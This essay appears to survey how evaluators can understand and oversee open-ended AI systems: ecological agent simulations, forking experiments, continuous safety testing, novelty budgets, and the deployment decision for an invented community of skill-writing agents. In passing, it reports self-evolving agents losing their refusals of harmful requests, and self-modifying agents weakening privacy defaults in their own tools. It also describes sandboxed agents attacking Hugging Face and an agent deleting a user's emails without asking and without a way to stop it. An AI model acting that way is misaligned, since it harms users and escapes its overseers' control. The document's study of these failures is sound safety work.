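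A central record of ancestry is harder to maintain when thousands of processors each simulate part of the population. Hereditary stratigraphy, a method from Matthew Moreno, Emily Dolson and Charles Ofria, stores this information in the organisms themselves. Each offspring inherits its parent's list of random tags and adds a new one, so two organisms share tags up to the point where their lineages split. To save memory, organisms keep only some of the tags. If two organisms have the same tag for generation 5,000 but different tags for generation 5,100, and kept none in between, their last common ancestor lived in that interval.

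Reconstruction can also go wrong by chance. An 8-bit tag has a 1 in 256 chance of matching an unrelated one, which would make a split look more recent than it was. Longer tags reduce this error but use more memory. An evaluator can measure how accurate reconstruction is by testing it on a smaller run with a complete record. Language-model agents that copy skills from several others have no single parent, so their record needs a link to every source.

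### Compasses, beaches and extinction

Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, altered much larger systems, with populations of more than 60,000 agents. Each agent has its own small neural network and lives on a grid, where it needs water, energy and biomass. Its only reward for collecting enough of them is that it can produce a copy of itself with small random changes to the network.

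One of the worlds is a beach beside an ocean. Agents without a compass strayed onto the land, failed to find their way back to the water, and died. Their bodies carried biomass from the water to the land, until the water could no longer feed the population. In worlds where agents had a sensor for direction, some evolved a way to walk inland, eat the biomass left by the dead and return. The team calls this mining, and counts it as having occurred when the free biomass on land drops at least 10% below its peak. They ran four populations in each condition for up to two million steps:

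| Squares per side | Mining, with compass | Mining, without | Extinct, with compass | Extinct, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 512 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 64 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

In a larger set of 192 runs, the team estimated that a compass multiplied the rate at which populations discovered mining by about 35 (95% interval 14–89), and that enlarging the world from 128 to 512 squares per side multiplied it by about 6 (3.6–10.2). The team's detailed analysis shows that mining comes sooner in large worlds, although one sentence in the main text states the opposite.

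The experimenters changed the compass directly, so the evidence that it has an effect is convincing. How it produces that effect is less certain. It may help partly by keeping populations alive for longer, since an extinct population can't discover mining.

The effect of world size is harder to interpret because changing it alters several things at once. Larger worlds started with more agents, so the team varied the starting number from 128 to 8,192 in a world of fixed size. This had little effect, since all the populations reached a similar size within 50,000 steps. Increasing the initial biomass made mining more common and extinction rarer, probably because it supported larger populations.

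Bejjani and colleagues also asked whether a large world behaves like the average of many small ones. They compared 4 worlds of 512 squares per side, 16 of 256 and 64 of 128, so that each group covered the same total area. Mining evolved in all 4 of the largest worlds and in 15 of the 16 medium ones, but less reliably in the smallest, where many populations died out. They conclude that a world's size changes its ecology.

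This comparison doesn't exclude a simpler explanation, that a large world simply has more chances to discover mining. Suppose a small world has a 50% chance of discovering it. A world of 512 squares per side has room for 16 small ones. Even if these 16 parts never interacted, at least three would discover mining 99.8% of the time. In the first set of small-world runs, mining cleared an average of 58% of the biomass on land. Three successes at about the same time would therefore clear about 11% of the large world's land biomass, enough to count as mining there. Bejjani and colleagues also suggest that larger populations benefit from trying more mutations. Building walls inside a large world would help show whether the connections between its parts matter as well.

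Their experiments with vision show how a confounding factor can weaken a plausible explanation. In an ocean world of 512 squares per side, agents that could see nearby squares had populations more than twice as large as blind agents did, and spent more time eating and less time moving. They also made 0.75 kills per attack, compared with 0.38 for blind agents, which suggests that sight made them better hunters. But blind agents sometimes crowded together, which may make an attack more likely to kill something. In the world of 128 squares per side, they made more kills per attack than sighted agents (0.85 compared with 0.78). The team acknowledges that crowding confounds the comparison. An evaluator could remove this effect by placing both kinds of agent among the same arrangement of targets.

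All these comparisons changed the agents from the beginning of a run. They show that a compass helps mining evolve, but not whether established miners still need it. Forking a population of miners and disabling the compasses in one copy would test this.

### Chance, cost and interacting causes

Bejjani and colleagues found that repeating an experiment with the same random seed did not reliably reproduce its results, because graphics chips may add numbers in a different order each time and the tiny rounding differences grow. So when an evaluator alters one of two copies that share a seed, any difference between them might not come from the alteration. The evaluator still needs to run several altered and several unaltered copies.

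Those forks can take a lot of computing time and money. The largest beach runs took about 10 hours each on one high-end graphics chip. Ten altered and ten unaltered forks from each of five states would take about 1,000 hours of chip time if each fork ran that long. For language-model agents, Earle and colleagues estimate that a long Picbreeder run costs $10,000, so 50 forks of that length would cost $500,000. Shorter forks need less computing time but can miss slow effects. In the world of 512 squares per side, three of the four populations without a compass survived for more than 900,000 steps before dying out, so they would have looked viable in a test half that long.

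Causes also interact, and removing single parts can't reveal every interaction. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains that history matters to evolution when a mutation is beneficial only alongside certain earlier ones. In one of the Avida populations, EQU seemed to need only 17 instructions, although the shortest program that Lenski and colleagues could write by hand needed 19. The evolved program was partly redundant, so some instructions that contributed to EQU appeared unnecessary when the team disabled them one at a time. Testing every pair would reveal more, but a program of 60 instructions has 1,770 pairs, and a population of interacting agents has far more.

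### Looking inside single agents

Forks can show that a part matters without showing how it works. Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network produces its behaviour, for example by finding which inputs activate particular neurons. Disabling instructions in Avida's programs serves a similar purpose, and *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution* examines how a more elaborate behaviour, measuring the distance travelled, evolved in Avida. In the beach world, an evaluator could give a miner's network false compass readings and check whether the miner turns the wrong way.

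Ecoffet and colleagues warn that many interpretability methods require manual analysis and suit only particular kinds of network, whereas an open-ended search may invent new kinds. They want automatic methods and suggest starting by applying existing ones to agents from current open-ended systems. Automation would also help researchers study more agents, since each of the 60,000 agents in the largest worlds has a different network and people could study only a small sample by hand.

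A complete explanation of every network would still leave out much of what happens in the population. The agents without a compass had no rule for moving biomass onto the land, but as they moved, ate and died, their bodies ended up there, which caused the populations to collapse. Bejjani and colleagues could explain the collapse because they had also recorded how much biomass lay on the beach.

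## Decide whether the system is understood well enough to continue or deploy

Whoever runs an open-ended system usually has to decide what to do with it before anyone can fully explain it. Suppose a company runs a community of language-model agents that write small programs, or skills, and share them inside a sandbox, a closed test environment. After 40 weeks the agents have written two million skills. The company wants to know whether to let the run continue and whether its customers can use the results. It has five readings (all invented):

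| Reading | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty rises: new kinds of skill that last a month go from 20 to 35 a week, against a steady 6 in the neutral control | Selection keeps preserving new kinds, under this behaviour descriptor | Whether the new kinds are useful or safe |
| Diversity is flat: inverse Simpson stays near 50 | No few kinds have taken over | Whether they are still the same kinds, and whether rare ones are multiplying |
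| Complexity rises no faster than in the neutral control: average length goes from 80 to 120 lines in both | Chance is enough to explain the rise | Whether a few lineages have grown elaborate because it helps them |
| The sample is clean: none of 3,000 random skills is harmful | At most about 0.1% of the skills so far are harmful, if the readers can recognise harm | Whether any are harmful, and what the next ones will be like |
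| Forks diverge: 20 forks from week 30 mostly end with different kinds in the lead | The state at week 30 had not settled which kinds would lead | Whether the forks also differ in how much harm they could do |

Novelty can rise while diversity stays flat if new kinds replace old ones as fast as they arrive. This can also happen if the new kinds stay rare, because rare kinds barely affect the inverse Simpson index. Counting the kinds in samples of equal size would help to distinguish these two cases.

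The clean sample and the forks matter most for the decision. The sample covers only the past 40 weeks, and the forks suggest that the system could behave in many different ways over the next ten, so the sample is weak evidence of what it will do in week 50.

Whether this is enough depends on what the company wants to do. Letting the run continue in the sandbox for another month seems reasonable if the sandbox is sound, but connecting customers to the live community does not. If customers installed 50,000 skills a week and 0.1% were harmful, there would be 50 harmful installations a week. To show that the number is below 5 a week, the company would need to read a sample of 30,000 skills and find none harmful. That would take 500 hours at a minute each, and the result would cover only the skills written so far. A better choice is to pick 200 useful skills, spend an hour examining each, and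 release them as fixed copies that the agents can't change.

### Why a safety judgement expires

An approved agent can have a descendant that fails the same safety check. Sheth and colleagues write the estimated risk of an artifact A at time t as

R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t]

where h(A) is the harm it does and M_t is what the observer has learned by then. With ε as the highest acceptable risk, certification fails if

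∃ t < t′ < t*: R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε and R_t(A_t*) > ε

Both estimates have the subscript t, so they come from the same observer at the same moment. Suppose in week 0 the observer estimates the current agent's risk at 0.002 and expects it to double every ten weeks. If the threshold ε is 0.01, the forecast crosses it after about 23 weeks, and the evaluator can write that date on the approval.

The formula leaves out a worse case, in which the observer rates every future agent at 0.002 in week 0 and only learns enough to rate the next one at 0.03 in week 39. No expiry date set in week 0 would have helped. This is probably the more common problem in open-ended systems, because their later artifacts are hard to predict. A single test before release therefore can't be enough.

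Novelty alone doesn't make an approval expire. For example, a program that composes ever stranger melodies may stay below ε forever. Sheth and colleagues similarly say that their matching condition for alignment with human values doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone.

There is good evidence that safety can decline in agents that learn from experience. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that save notes from past tasks and reuse them. Those past tasks were all harmless and the underlying models never changed, yet the share of harmful browser requests that a GPT-4o agent carried out rose from 37% to 51%. When the team replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, the share was 38%, so the increase came from the notes' content. The notes mostly describe how to get things done, which seems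 to make agents more likely to act when they should refuse.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger change. A coding agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it accumulated strategies from ordinary programming tasks, and 54.4% afterwards. The share of attacks that succeeded rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, so many of the requests it no longer refused still failed as attacks.

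Safety doesn't always decline at the same pace. The Harbin team retested household tasks every 20 steps and found that safety worsened early and didn't recover. When Shao and colleagues retested models that were training themselves, safety fell gradually over 200 steps. An evaluator should therefore test often at the start and keep testing after the results look stable.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) shows that self-modification can cause failures that a test of the original agent would miss. It compared personal-assistant agents that rewrite their own instructions, memory or tools with matched agents that can't. The team searched for safety tests that the fixed agents would pass and the self-modifying agents would fail. In the resulting set of 720 tests, the self-modifying agents failed 316 and the fixed agents failed none. Across all 3,435 candidate tests that the search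 produced, the self-modifying agents failed 32% (1,105) and the fixed agents failed 24% (833). Both sets of figures come from a search for failures, so they don't measure how often such agents fail in ordinary use.

### Continuous evaluation

The obvious remedy is to keep testing, as Sheth and colleagues propose. Safety engineers have reached the same conclusion about other changing systems. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that fixed safety arguments for autonomous systems may become obsolete as operating conditions change. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that assurance last only while its assumptions hold, and that it either expire after a set time or be downgraded automatically after a material change.

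This requires someone to write the assumptions down. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes linking each safety claim to its evidence and to the conditions under which that evidence holds. In the invented run, the claim that at most 0.1% of skills are harmful assumes that the readers can recognise harm and that the skills can't reach the internet. If the company gives the agents web access, the claim lapses immediately, even if its expiry date hasn't passed.

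"Material change" is harder to define when the system changes every hour. One workable trigger for a new review is a sample with far more new kinds of behaviour than the Good–Turing estimate predicted, since the old approval may not cover them.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year. Lowering the rate to 0.1% reduces that chance to 5%, but the test will miss more real problems. A sensible compromise is to investigate when a sensitive test raises an alarm and stop the run only when a stricter test does.

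*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) suggests comparing each version with earlier ones and setting alert thresholds. Comparing only with the previous version would allow a slow decline. If the threshold lets each version be 0.1 percentage points worse than the last, the system can get 4 points worse over 40 versions without triggering an alert. The evaluator should also compare each version with the first approved one.

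Medicine is a useful precedent because regulators approve drugs without knowing everything about them. Weidinger and colleagues describe staged trials and reporting that continues after approval. Reports to a US database helped identify heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and adjusted dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. Unlike a vaccine, a self-modifying agent can change while reports come in, so each report has to record which version it concerns.

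### Tests that change with the system

Fixed tests also grow stale, because they don't cover abilities that the system acquires later. Sheth and colleagues want benchmarks that adapt their tasks, environments or criteria as the system changes. The difficulty is that a falling score could then mean a worse agent or a harder test. Saved copies solve this, as these invented pass rates show:

| Agent | Tests from week 1 | Tests from week 40 |
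|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 95% | 82% |
| Week 40 | 95% | 70% |

The newer tests are harder, since the week 1 agent scores 13 points lower on them than on the old tests. The week 40 agent scores 12 points below the week 1 agent on the newer tests, so the agent has also become less safe. Running only the old tests would show no change, and comparing 95% with 70% would make the decline look about twice as large as it is.

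Sheth and colleagues also suggest overseers that evolve alongside the system. These might keep up with new kinds of artifact better than people can, but evaluators would also need to save copies of the overseers and test them on cases with known answers, because an overseer's scores alone don't show whether it has drifted.

### Budgets for novelty and complexity

A developer can make the system change more slowly instead of testing it faster. Sheth and colleagues propose budgets that limit how much successive artifacts may differ or how fast their complexity may grow. This would give reviewers time to understand one change before the next arrives.

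A limit on each step doesn't limit the total change, though. If every artifact can be up to 1 unit from its parent, a lineage can be 100 units from its ancestor after 100 steps. Small changes can also have large effects. In one *SEABench* case, an agent revised a tool so that hiding sensitive details became an option instead of the default. The edit is tiny by most measures of code, but it can expose someone's sensitive details.

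Another of their proposals is to keep exploration within a fixed distance of behaviour already known to be safe. This limits the total number of distinguishable artifacts, but it also ends open-endedness. For example, if the descriptor is a single number between 0 and 10 and differences below 0.5 don't count, there are at most 21 distinguishable artifacts. To keep the system open-ended, people would have to extend the permitted region after each review.

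A budget therefore works best as an allowance between reviews. The system can use it up at any speed, then must wait until someone has examined the results. The size of the allowance should depend on changes in what artifacts can do, such as which files they can read, as well as on the length of their code. The right size is an open question because Sheth and colleagues propose budgets as a research direction and haven't tested them.

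### How much understanding does safety need?

Hughes and colleagues argue that people can't give a system informed direction unless they at least partly understand the significance of what it produces. If its output becomes too complex for people to learn from, the system may be unsafe. It is also no longer open-ended for them, because it fails the learnability condition. They conclude that safe and useful systems must help their observers keep understanding the output, for instance by being designed to teach.

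This is a strong argument against building systems that nobody can follow, but learnability isn't a test of safety. A Go program can become too strange for an average player to learn from without endangering anyone, and an observer might get steadily better at predicting a series of increasingly dangerous programs. Loss of learnability is best treated as a warning that human review is no longer informative. The system will keep producing things after that point, whether or not we still call it open-ended.

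Hughes and colleagues also accept that some failures may be impossible to foresee, and they want systems that adapt to such failures and grow stronger. This approach works only if people can still respond after the failure.

Ecoffet and colleagues are less sure that anyone can control an open-ended search without stifling it. They compare a society that lets scientists study and share anything with one where a central agency decides everything. The open society may discover weapons it would rather not have, and the controlled one may discover very little. They say they can make few recommendations with confidence.

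Attempts to control biological systems have had mixed results. Interventions in ecosystems, such as the release of cane toads, have often gone wrong, but breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. One difference is that the breeders could select again in every generation, whereas nobody could recall the toads. If this difference explains the results, control is more realistic while a system is in the laboratory than after release. Two examples can't establish this, but the possibility is a good reason to keep deployment reversible.

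They also propose two experiments that would inform a decision to deploy. The first would test whether a search can find many new behaviours without ever trying a forbidden one, such as crashing a robot into a wall. This matters when trying a behaviour could do damage. The second would move agents evolved in one simulator to a more realistic one, to approximate a move to the real world using fewer resources.

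A different approach is to limit what the system can affect, so that less depends on understanding it. Sheth and colleagues recommend sandboxes and limits on real-world actions while oversight methods mature. Their definition of risk supports this, because if nothing the system can do causes harm above ε, then R_t can't exceed ε, however little the observer knows.

The weak point is the limit on each artifact's expected harm. Suppose an artifact does 0.001 units of harm inside a sandbox and 100 units if it escapes. Keeping its expected harm below 0.01 units requires a chance of escape below about 1 in 11,000. A claim that the chance is that low needs evidence, because OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. A limit per artifact also doesn't cap total harm, since a million artifacts that each do 0.001 units of harm do 1,000 units together. Useful products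 eventually have to leave the sandbox, so someone still has to understand them.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because different decisions require different knowledge. Running the system in a sandbox mainly requires understanding the sandbox, while releasing a fixed skill requires understanding that skill. Hughes and colleagues' standard seems right for releasing the whole evolving system, which requires knowing how the system will change.

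### Value that shows late

Evaluation can also do harm by eliminating things too early. *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) makes this case about AI research. It builds on an argument by Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman (a co-author of the paper) that ideas often become valuable in ways their originators didn't anticipate. Biologists call the equivalent in evolution exaptation. For example, bones that once worked the jaw became part of the mammalian ear. An idea has to survive until its new use appears, and a field that rewards only benchmark scores may abandon it first. The LSTM, a type of neural network published in 1997, attracted little attention for years while other methods did better on benchmarks, but it later powered widely used voice assistants.

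Lotfi and colleagues admit that nobody can observe the discoveries that never happened, and that all the famous examples are ideas that survived. They reply that conservationists can't say which lost species would have proved essential either, yet people still accept the case for protecting biodiversity. That comparison justifies protecting neglected ideas to some extent, but it doesn't establish how much. The examples also leave out the ideas that deserved neglect, so we can't tell how often patience leads to a discovery.

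In a software run, an evaluator can test whether deleting low-scoring lineages changes what evolves later by deleting them in one set of forks, keeping them in another, and comparing the results. The Avida work suggests that deleting them can matter, since in one program the EQU function depended on a harmful mutation.

The argument applies to keeping a low-scoring skill, not to releasing it. The company can store the skill, and even let agents build on it in the sandbox, without giving it to a customer. Harm can also appear late, so the possibility that a skill has hidden value doesn't justify relaxing a safety threshold.

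Lotfi and colleagues' concern about safety metrics is harder to answer. People disagree about what counts as safe, and researchers who settle on one score too soon may stop looking for what it misses. Standards written into law would be especially hard to revise.

### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues claim that open-ended AI faces a structural trade-off in which improving any two of speed, novelty and safety necessarily makes the third worse. Their example is OpenClaw, whose skill registry grew quickly and had hundreds of vulnerabilities. The trade-off could explain these vulnerabilities, but so could a lack of basic security checks.

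When reviewer hours are fixed, the share of work reviewers can check falls as the agents work faster or produce more novel skills. Suppose the company's reviewers have 100 hours a week, and a familiar skill takes 3 minutes to check while an unfamiliar one takes 30. If the agents write 1,000 skills a week and 20% are unfamiliar, checking them all takes 140 hours, so the reviewers can check about 71% of the work. If the agents work twice as fast, that falls to 36%. If every skill were familiar, the reviewers could check all 1,000 in 50 hours. Hiring more reviewers or giving them better tools relaxes the limit, so the limit comes from the budget for oversight rather than from open-endedness itself.

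*SEABench* includes a better method, a monitor that read one model's reasoning and caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs while wrongly flagging 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% when the fault lay in instructions or memory, but only 55% when it lay inside a tool. Das and colleagues also found that Kimi K2.5 completed fewer tasks and was less safe when it revised its own tools.

The claim that novelty requires accepting a safety problem is more convincing for a system that already uses its oversight well. For most other systems, it would be a mistake to accept the problem before trying the easy improvements.

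### What to disclose

A report should let a reader disagree with the decision. For the invented run, it could contain the following:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observer | Five security engineers, and a judge model that stayed the same throughout |
| Behaviour descriptor | The files a skill reads, the functions it calls and the skills it depends on, all chosen before week 1 |
| Controls | A neutral control in which agents install skills at random, reset weekly, and 20 unaltered forks from week 30 |
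| Failed measures | Compressed size, which ranked random code highest, and an embedding score that kept rising in a stalled run |
| Share of output read | 3,000 of 2,000,000 skills (0.15%), chosen at random and read by people |
| Approval | Four more weeks in the sandbox, and release of 200 fixed skills |
| Findings that would stop the run | Any contact with an outside address, or one harmful skill in the weekly random sample of 300 |

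Failed measures belong in the report because an evaluator who tries enough measures will find one that looks good by chance. If a useless measure has a 5% chance of a favourable result, 20 independent useless measures have a 64% chance of at least one favourable result.

Before the run continues, evaluators should write down which findings would stop it and how likely their checks are to catch them. A weekly sample of 300 skills has a 95% chance of including a harmful one if 1% are harmful, but only a 26% chance if 0.1% are. Evaluators should also record who can stop the run and when they last tested the off switch. Sheth and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that condensed its memory and lost an instruction to ask before acting. It began deleting its user's emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely.
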